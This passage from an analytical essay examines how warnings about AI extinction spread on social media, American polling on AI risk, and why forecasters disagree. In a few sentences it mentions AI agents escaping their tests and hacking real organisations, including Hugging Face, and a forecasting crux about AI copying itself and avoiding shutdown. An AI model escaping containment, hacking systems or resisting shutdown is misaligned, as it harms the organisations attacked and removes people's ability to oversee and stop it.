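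Surveys have found less damage from false alarms. In a 2019 study of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter. People didn't know the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents who had faced two hurricanes in 1996 and found little sign that a false alarm for the first had made them less willing to evacuate for the second.

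If this holds for AI, most people won't remember who predicted what, and a failed date will do less harm than Yudkowsky fears. It may still matter to journalists and officials who follow the subject, and the title of AI 2027 makes its date unusually easy to remember. The comparison is also limited because residents of tornado country have seen tornadoes. The nearest equivalents for AI are smaller disasters, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and these can make a warning of extinction more believable.

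A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Conversation among Cade Metz Michael Vassar Jessica Taylor* thought the AI-risk movement could justifiably lose credibility for crying wolf, even though superintelligence might still be a danger five or fifteen years later. The commenter wished someone prominent would agree that superintelligence would kill everyone but predict that it would arrive late, so that one credible messenger would be left, but wondered whether credibility really works like that.

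Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published an experiment in 2015 that offers some encouragement to forecasters who give honest probabilities. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. But they could check each forecast against the weather, which gave them a chance to learn what the probabilities meant.

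## How extinction warnings spread on social media

The people who came across a probability of human extinction in September 2026 found it on X, in a reply to a man most of them had never heard of. Few of them had practice checking probabilities against outcomes, unlike the people in the road-salting experiment, who got a probability every night and could check it against the weather.

### Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply

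Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on the evening of 8 September. He had spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In the first post he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In another, quoted in English in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might "kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

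Coxon thought the AI companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. He didn't reveal a secret accident or, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out, call the safety work fake. The next day he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but was worried about the future.

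Coxon's testimony was mostly about what his colleagues believed, and some of them quickly confirmed it. Evan Hubinger wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon, and Lichtenberg quotes Benton calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

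People who called Hubinger's post a blunder assumed that he was writing for colleagues and had forgotten that others would read it, while those who called it marketing assumed that he was writing for investors. Serazio (2026) was still making the marketing argument in October, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. But the warnings had led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just before Anthropic sold its shares, so Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* concludes that if this was marketing, it was "a massive failure".

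### What 169 million views measure

The table compares Coxon's thread with two earlier resignation posts, using figures from Lichtenberg, paddo, and Geudens's *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (2026). According to Lichtenberg's article, *Fortune* used generative AI as a research tool and had an editor check the results.

| Who resigned | Main complaint | Views | Reposts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
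| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | no figure |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | about 1 million in 48 hours | about 5,000 in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | the companies are "gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days | 162,000 in four days |

The first post in Coxon's thread on X got more than 100 million views. Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but someone who sees a post on a phone and again on a laptop counts as two views. The first post doesn't mention extinction, so readers learned that AI might kill everyone only if they read further or saw the news. Nobody seems to have reported how many did.

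Coxon got about one repost for every thousand views, while Sharma got about five. Some drop is normal when a post spreads beyond its first audience, because it reaches people who care less about the subject. Still, Coxon's post doesn't seem to have spread because the average viewer was unusually keen to share it.

None of these numbers measures belief, because people repost things to mock them and most viewers do nothing. To find out whether the thread changed anyone's mind, a researcher would have had to question the same people before and after they read it, as Kestin and Soares did with 89 people at Harvard.

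### Why this post and not the others

Coxon's post spread further than Leike's partly because its message was clearer, although Lichtenberg calls the two posts "nearly identical." Leike complained mainly about priorities at one company. According to Tech Brew (2026), Sharma posted a two-page, footnoted letter about several interconnected crises and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Coxon said in a few short sentences that two famous companies were gambling with everyone's lives. But a clear message can't be the whole explanation, because campaigners had been saying the same thing for years.

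Endorsement by colleagues probably helped the warning spread. Axios wrote that Hubinger's support had made it "vastly more explosive", and that support certainly gave reporters a second story. But Lichtenberg doesn't think two other episodes had a comparable effect. In 2024, Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some of Anthropic's co-founders, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

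It is hard to tell from the timing what drove the views. The post had over 115 million views by the day after Coxon resigned and over 150 million by the following afternoon, according to Forlini (2026). About two-thirds of the eventual total arrived within roughly a day, before most of the political response, but Hubinger also posted on that first day. An hourly count would show whether views jumped after his reply, but I know of no published one.

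Earlier in 2026, AI agents escaped from their tests and hacked real organisations. When a presenter on American public radio asked what had changed since previous warnings, Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, began with those incidents. The writer Jasmine Sun similarly says in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that people in the mainstream media had long dismissed such warnings as speculation about what AI might do, until a real event changed their minds. She isn't sure that the public is worried about extinction itself. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied that extinction is what gets the public's attention.

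This explanation fits the order of events, but so does anything else that changed between February and September, such as anger over data centres. Lichtenberg points to polls in which opposition to them became the majority view in February and March, around the time Sharma left. Someone already annoyed about electricity bills might welcome another reason to distrust AI companies. A researcher could check whether the people who shared Coxon's post had already been complaining about data centres.

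A post from February 2026, the month of Sharma's letter, counts against both explanations. "Something Big Is Happening", written by an AI investor, got well over 100 million views, according to Stewartson (2026) in *AI could kill all humans!*. Stewartson is hostile to the whole genre, and I wouldn't rely on his exact figure. But if it is roughly right, an alarming post about AI could find a huge audience before the summer's hacks and before opinion had fully turned against data centres. The post was about AI progress, though, so the events of 2026 may still have mattered for warnings about extinction in particular.

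Coxon also had help. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting. Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked advocacy groups to amplify the thread, and calls the result "opportunistic media coordination". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), describing a well-organised strategy by a movement that Coxon had belonged to before he worked at either company.

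Coxon probably needed some help, because this was his first tweet, according to *The Singularity Paradox*, and he can't have had much of an audience. Well-known people soon gave him one. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* lists the billionaire Bill Ackman, Andrew Yang and Krystal Ball among those who responded. But campaigners often arrange exclusives and ask their friends for reposts, and almost none of them get 100 million views. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the tweet to spread so widely.

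The last factor is chance, which people tend to underrate because a famous success looks inevitable afterwards. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers put some of them in eight separate groups, where they could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but a few early downloads made a big difference to the rest.

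I suspect the events of 2026 made it likely that someone's post would spread widely, and that luck had a lot to do with why it was Coxon's and why it happened in September. A single case can't show how much the events and luck each contributed.

### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran, who also coined "preference falsification", and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999 how a fear can grow by being repeated. They called this an availability cascade. It works roughly like this:

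1. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic.
2. Somebody describes a danger vividly, and others repeat the description.
3. The danger now comes to mind more easily, so it seems more likely even to people who have learned nothing new about it.
4. Some of those people repeat it in turn. Others have doubts but keep them quiet, because they don't want to look callous or ignorant.

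The fourth step feeds back into the third. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built on a chemical dump. They thought the public was far more afraid than the evidence of harm justified, although the site did contain chemicals.

A cascade can also make people less worried. For years, most people who heard about AI extinction heard it as a joke, which may have made the danger seem less likely than their own reading would have suggested. Those jokes are no more evidence about the danger than the surge of alarm in September is.

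### Information cascades

In an availability cascade, people misjudge a danger because they keep hearing about it, but an information cascade can happen even if everyone reasons well. Economists worked out the theory of information cascades in 1992.

Suppose a warning is initially as likely to be true as false, and people decide one after another which it is. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see what the earlier people decided, but not their hints.

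The first person follows her hint and says the warning is true. The second person's hint agrees, so he says the same. If it had disagreed, he would have had one hint each way, and we can suppose he would have trusted his own. The third person can therefore work out that the first two hints both favoured the warning. They outnumber her own, so she says "true" even if hers points the other way. The fourth person learns nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everybody after him.

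A thousand people may eventually agree, but their agreement still rests on two hints. The chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84\%$$

If all thousand people had announced their hints, the majority would almost certainly have been right. The cascade loses nearly all of that information, but it is still right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for any one person alone. So the fact that a warning spread through a cascade is no reason to think it false.

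These people change their minds because of what they see others do, whereas the ten researchers in the earlier example about silence were only waiting for others to speak up before saying what they already believed. Both processes can suddenly fill a feed with agreement, and we can't tell from the feed which one happened.

Endorsements of Coxon's post added more evidence when the endorsers had information of their own. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on AI safety, so their support counted for something, though less than three independent opinions would have, because they have probably seen much of the same evidence. Ackman called the post concerning but probably knew little beyond what was in it, so his support brought more readers but hardly any evidence. Lichtenberg similarly warns that Coxon's enormous reach doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Geoffrey Hinton's.

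### Context collapse

Social media researchers call it "context collapse" when one message reaches several audiences that the speaker would normally address differently. A man might tell a story one way to his friends and another way to his grandmother. If he posts it on X, his friends, his grandmother, his employer and several thousand strangers all read the same version.

Hubinger's ">10%", for example, can express deep uncertainty inside a laboratory, but outsiders hear it as an intolerable safety failure, as in the earlier comparison with an aircraft maker. Insiders have also heard higher numbers from colleagues they like, and they know the speaker means some future superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

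Hubinger soon added some of the missing context in a follow-up, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Insiders would probably have assumed this, but Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, got many questions at his synagogue that week, and his mother asked whether she should withdraw some money and hide it under a mattress.

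Outsiders who were alarmed may have come closer to Hubinger's meaning than those who decided it was a publicity stunt. The Next Web is right that a personal probability for an unprecedented event isn't a measurement, but someone who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 30% hasn't described a safe product. Hubinger also said in plain English that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control, which isn't reassuring even to a reader who knows laboratory slang.

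People usually deal with context collapse by wording things differently for each audience. Coxon complained that executives did this, speaking frankly in private and soothingly in public, and he deliberately showed the public what they said in private. A company that responds by teaching its researchers to avoid percentages may cause less panic, but it would also confirm his complaint.

### Does moral or frightening language spread further?

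Lambert's simplest explanation for the spread of Coxon's post is that "fear sells". The research on sharing gives this only patchy support.

In 2017 William Brady and colleagues examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each extra word that was both moral and emotional, such as "greed" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested how well a model based on these words predicted retweets in new data. It did no better than a deliberately silly model based on how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Brady's group has since pooled 27 studies and put the average effect at about 13% per word, so the effect may well be real but smaller than the first study suggested.

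The effect also varies with the subject. *Understanding Stay-at-home Attitudes through Framing Analysis of Tweets* (2022) reports no significant link between moral framing and retweets during the pandemic, though more positive tweets were retweeted slightly more. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) looked separately at anger, disgust and contempt, the emotions people use to condemn others, and found that false rumours spread more than true ones when they contained many words expressing these emotions. Coxon's thread condemned two companies, so it might have benefited from the same tendency, but his claim is a forecast and nobody can yet tell whether it is true.

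The evidence on fear is mixed. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman's 2012 study of nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles found that more anxious articles were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, and angrier ones more likely still. A later analysis of the website Upworthy's randomised tests of about 105,000 headlines found that each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, but fearful words lowered it slightly. The Upworthy result is better evidence about cause and effect because readers saw the headlines at random, although it measures clicks rather than shares.

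Even the largest of these effects is far too small to explain Coxon's reach. He got about 28 times as many views as Leike. If each moral-emotional word adds 20%, he would have needed 18 more of them than Leike used, and at 13% he would have needed 27. His first post has 39 words in all, and many of them just say where he had worked. (Views and retweets aren't the same thing, so this is only a rough check.)

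### What nobody has counted

Most claims about how online opinion on AI doom has changed rely on people's impressions of their own feeds. One of the few direct counts is small and dates from spring 2019, when researchers collected 300 tweets that mentioned AI and found that 172 were actually about it. Of those, eight were about existential risk, six about economic inequality and seven about discrimination. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) treats this as a check that people were discussing these issues at all, and eight tweets can show little more than that.

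Online reactions to AI are hard to measure by computer. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) followed the discussion around an open letter on AI. The researchers tried several programs that score whether a text is positive or negative, but the scores did not show a change in the conversation that the researchers could see for themselves, so they coded keywords instead. Posts about extinction are probably especially hard to score, because people who fear that AI will kill everyone use the same words as people who mock the idea.

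The newest study, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), measures hostility to generative AI. It covers insults such as "clanker", a name for AI systems, and sabotage tools such as Nepenthes, which uses an endless maze of pages to trap programs that collect training data. According to the paper, the field still lacks a systematic understanding of this conflict. Much of the hostility is about AI companies taking artists' work, which can infuriate people who don't believe in superintelligence.

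I found no study that compares discussion of AI extinction on X, Reddit and Hacker News, or that measures it on any of them before and after Coxon's thread. So we don't know whether ridicule declined after September or only became harder to notice among other posts. Studies are lacking partly because X ended free access to its data in 2023 and Reddit began charging heavy users of its data the same year. Hacker News still lets anyone download its comments, so someone could count the mentions of extinction there in a weekend, though the result would tell us more about programmers than about the public.

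## Where opinion divides over AI risk, and where it does not

Nobody has properly measured what people on X or Reddit think about the risk of human extinction from AI, but pollsters asked thousands of Americans about it in 2026. Republicans and Democrats gave more similar answers than online arguments would suggest. Opinions differ far more among forecasters who study AI full-time.

### Disagreement and dislike

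Political scientists distinguish issue polarisation, in which groups move apart in what they believe or want, from affective polarisation, in which they come to dislike and distrust each other. Either can happen without the other. Two economists may disagree completely about rent control and remain friends, and supporters of rival football clubs may loathe each other even though they vote the same way.

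Affective polarisation between American parties is already high. In autumn 2025, CBS News (2025) asked party supporters whether they saw the other side as political opposition or as enemies who might threaten their life or their entire way of life, and 49% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose "enemies". The question was not about AI, but people who see the other party as enemies may turn against a proposal as soon as that party adopts it.

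Sorting is easy to mistake for issue polarisation. It happens when people change their opinions to match their party's, but the country as a whole becomes no more divided.

Politicians can also be much further apart than their voters. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in 2005 that in America's "culture war", activists and candidates took extreme positions while most voters stayed near the middle.

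### What Americans told pollsters

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%.

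Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks these answers down by how people voted in 2024. Exactly 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters chose "almost certain". The moderate answers were close too, at 27% and 29%. The only sizeable difference was in the middle category, with 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters calling the risk significant. (These add up to 61% and 72%. The Express Tribune gives totals of 60% and 70%, and rounding doesn't quite explain the second discrepancy.)

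The two groups differed a little more about what to do. Overall, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Trump voters favoured the pause by only 44% to 40%, and Harris voters by 58% to 28%. If each group had about 700 people, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points between them, so these differences are probably real. But each answer combined a policy with a reason, so someone who wanted a pause but did not think today's AI was good enough had no answer that clearly fit.

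Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed adults on 24–28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, a much wider gap than on the *Politico* question about humanity's destruction. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September. By contrast, *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people and want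 to slow development without stopping it, and that these views don't closely follow age or party.

The lowest figure comes from a poll for the magazine *The Argument*, taken before the summer's hacks. In that poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | What they said | Share |
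| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Argument*, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Public First for *Politico*, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | adults | very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

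### Why the headline figures differ

Most of the spread from 27% to 73% could come from the wording. A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 10% wouldn't tell *The Argument* that extinction is likely. But she might well call it a moderate risk when *Politico* asks, and she would presumably tell Quinnipiac she was concerned. Those answers would put her in the 63% and the 73% but not the 27%, all with the same opinion.

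Timing could explain some of it too, since the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation both came after *The Argument*'s poll. But similar poll questions got similar answers before and after those events. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, one point below the AP-NORC figure for late September. The two surveys aren't exactly comparable, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May. These results don't suggest that the public changed its mind in September, although people can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills without thinking about extinction at all.

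The 17% who call humanity's destruction almost certain are hard to take literally, because they would amount to more than 40 million adults and very few Americans live as if the end were coming. Some presumably mean that nothing lasts forever, since the question said "eventually". Others may not have been paying attention. In 2013, 4% of Americans told a pollster that lizard people control society, and in Pew's test of an online survey open to volunteers, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

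People who believe in the danger seldom treat it as a political priority. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% of voters thought so and left AI off their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. Only 6% of all voters ranked AI that highly, so about two-thirds of this group did not expect it to kill everyone, and a politician who wants their votes would do better to ask about their other worries.

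National polls that repeated the extinction question after the midterm elections are hard to find. The November exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) were about data centres instead. Big majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed building one in their own community.

### The politicians

Donald Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing mainly that America has to stay ahead of China. Vice-President Vance is also suspicious of a slowdown. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, attacked Trump for calling the dangers "a hoax", according to Common Dreams.

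Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly with Bernie Sanders in September. Sanders told the audience that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. The leaders of AI companies don't line up by party either. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all just called for a slower pace, although two of the three possible pairs among them have fought in public for years.

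Trump's position became harder to describe at the end of September, when he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies and news broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Robert Wright, discussing the week with Shapira, thought Trump was "trying to avoid getting run over by the doom train". He guessed that the investigation would still be going at the election, when Republican candidates could point to it, and would then come to nothing. Both men take the risk of AI doom seriously and enjoy the thought of Trump having to give way, but the accord fits Wright's reading because it left companies to regulate themselves.

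Van Hollen's speech shows how someone can agree with the other side's voters and still make an issue more partisan. He said AI "should not be a partisan issue", but in the same video he said technology billionaires had financed Trump's return to the White House under an implicit deal that gave them a free hand on AI. He may be right about the money, but a Republican who shares his worry about losing control of AI then has to accept a corruption accusation against the president she voted for.

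AI companies and investors have tried to keep support in both parties. Their main political fund, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 and copied a fund the cryptocurrency industry had used to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million.

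The fund has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission, and its two leaders come from opposite parties. An industry that spends this way has little to gain from a partisan fight over AI, because whichever party it backed would sometimes lose.

The AI industry may not have gained much from its election spending. According to HR News, an analysis of election filings by *The Intercept* found that the two largest AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to closely fought races in the general election. *The Intercept* attributed this to the unpopularity of data centres and of AI itself. The outcome doesn't prove that spending is useless, because the money did help to beat one candidate the industry had targeted, and supporters of stricter rules have rich donors too.

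Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. AI probably wasn't the main reason, because Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result mostly to inflation and voters' concern about corruption.

### Whether leaders are pulling voters apart

In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* concluded from Ipsos data that AI had not yet become a partisan issue. People who work on AI policy often worry that it will. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had already begun, but by 2008 the gap between them was more than 30 points. One common explanation is that voters picked up cues from their leaders. In 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong such cues can be by asking students to judge a welfare policy. Most of them backed it if he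 told them their own party did, even when it was a policy their side would normally oppose.

The best evidence that something similar is happening with AI comes from Rutgers University, which asked people whether they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024, compared with 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans by August 2026. A change of president can explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, but AI itself can't.

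The reversal is weak evidence of polarisation, though, because the gap between the parties was 11 points before and 12 points afterwards, and overall confidence hardly moved from 46%. People seem more likely to have been judging whoever was in charge of AI at the time. The change didn't extend to views on policy, since 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

The partisan gap over the speed of AI seems to have widened, but the evidence comes from two organisations that use different panels and questions, which alone can shift a party's answers by several points. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the gap was 22 points. If both polls measured the same thing, 12% of Republicans would have stopped worrying about speed during the months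 when AI agents were breaking into other people's computers, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown would be the obvious explanation. The comparison would be far more convincing if either organisation repeated its own question.

The table shows the differences between parties. For the *Politico* questions, the columns show Harris and Trump voters, who aren't quite the same groups as Democrats and Republicans. The figures for expected effects come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026).

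| Opinion, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (September) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| The government should regulate AI strictly (August) | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (June) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI will have negative effects over the next decade (February–March) | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate (September) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
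| Companies should pause (September) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Democrats are more worried or more willing to restrict AI on every question except the first, but the partisan gap is small by American standards. More than half of Republicans disagree with Trump about the speed of AI, and majorities of both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

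Voters divide more sharply on how to restrain AI. Fox News (2026) asked in May whether America should coordinate its AI rules with other countries. Six in ten Democrats said yes, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The AP-NORC poll found a similar split, with Republicans caring more about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). This matters to anyone who wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence, because a halt would require support for a treaty as well as fear of the technology.

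The two parties are effectively tied on public trust over AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Both parties' shares were higher in an April poll by Fox News (2026), at 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, apparently because it gave people less encouragement to say "neither".

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that voters split along party lines when their leaders do, and that people who follow politics closely split first because they hear the leaders' cues. Republicans currently hear Trump on one side and Bannon on the other, which may be why the cues haven't had more effect. Zaller's theory implies that if leaders are dividing voters, the party gap should be widest among people who follow the news, which pollsters could check with data they already have. A more direct test would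 show people the same extinction warning, attribute it at random to Sanders or Bannon, and see who changes their answer.

None of these polls measures affective polarisation over AI. Pollsters usually measure it by asking how warmly people feel towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody seems to have asked this about doomers or accelerationists. Most Americans probably have no feelings about either. The closest figures concern company leaders. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of people said they trusted these leaders little or not at all. In *Politico*'s, about half of respondents thought that leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. These findings are compatible, because people can believe that a leader fears what he is building and still not trust him with it.

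### 2027 or 2050

Forecasters disagree mainly about when superintelligence will arrive, a question on which few voters have an opinion. In November 2026 the AI 2027 team all thought it likely that a superhuman AI researcher would exist in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported very different figures, with the median expert expecting AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

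These forecasts are for different milestones. An AI can outperform every AI researcher and still be a poor lawyer, so the first milestone should come earlier. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also requires most of the panel to agree that this has happened, and committees tend to agree on such things late.

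The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the chance of AGI by then is about 40%. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their confidence.

But definitions don't explain the whole gap. AI that can do all white-collar work is close to the institute's definition, and AI 2027 gives that a 35–65% chance before 2028. Timing may explain some of the rest. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before the summer's hacks and METR's report on Anthropic, and panelists may change their forecasts when they see the same evidence. But AI 2027 comes from a handful of people who work together, and its latest revision relies heavily on METR's report.

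### Twenty-two people who argued for weeks

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about extinction. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a study designed to settle their dispute. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study is old for this subject, and its participants had seen nothing more capable than GPT-4.

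The researchers recruited 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over several weeks they read each other's arguments and discussed them online and in calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The most useful cruxes would have an answer by 2030, so that everyone could see who was right.

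| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group lowered its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, and the sceptics raised theirs by 0.02 points. The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Laziness, confusion and differing short-term predictions each explained little of the disagreement. The participants had spent many hours on the project and seemed to understand the opposing arguments. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close the 20-point gap by about one point, averaged over the possible answers. For example,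 the average would be one point if there were a 20% chance of an answer that closed the gap by five points and any other answer left it unchanged.

No single event was likely to do more, because the two groups' estimates are so far apart. A sceptic's 0.12% chance of catastrophe is odds of about 1 to 830, while the concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A shocking event that was ten times as likely would raise her estimate only to 1.2%.

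Most of the disagreement concerned the longer run, where the sceptics expected slower change and more chances for people to adapt. The two groups also started with different assumptions about who had to prove their case. The sceptics thought extinction was so rare and so hard to cause that anyone predicting it needed very strong evidence. The concerned group thought creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. Weeks of discussion seldom change such assumptions, though they can correct a mistake about what AI can do.

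The two groups were much closer on a broader question. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, the median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant said 40%. So groups whose estimates for this century differed by a factor of more than 160 both thought AI might well go badly wrong eventually. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is.

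The institute has since checked the short-run forecasts from its larger 2022 tournament. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest, so a reader can't settle the larger dispute by trusting the best forecasters. It is also unclear how the participants in the 2023 study would interpret the events of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face is uncomfortably close to METR's question, but it isn't the same as agents surviving on their own while people try to shut them down.

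### Timelines as badges

By the end of 2023, people at parties in San Francisco were starting conversations with "What's your p(doom)?" People who ask it learn something about how a stranger thinks about AI, and they quickly learn who the stranger's friends are. They can learn the same things from a stranger's AI timeline, since whether someone predicts 2027 or laughs at that date probably indicates whether they read LessWrong.

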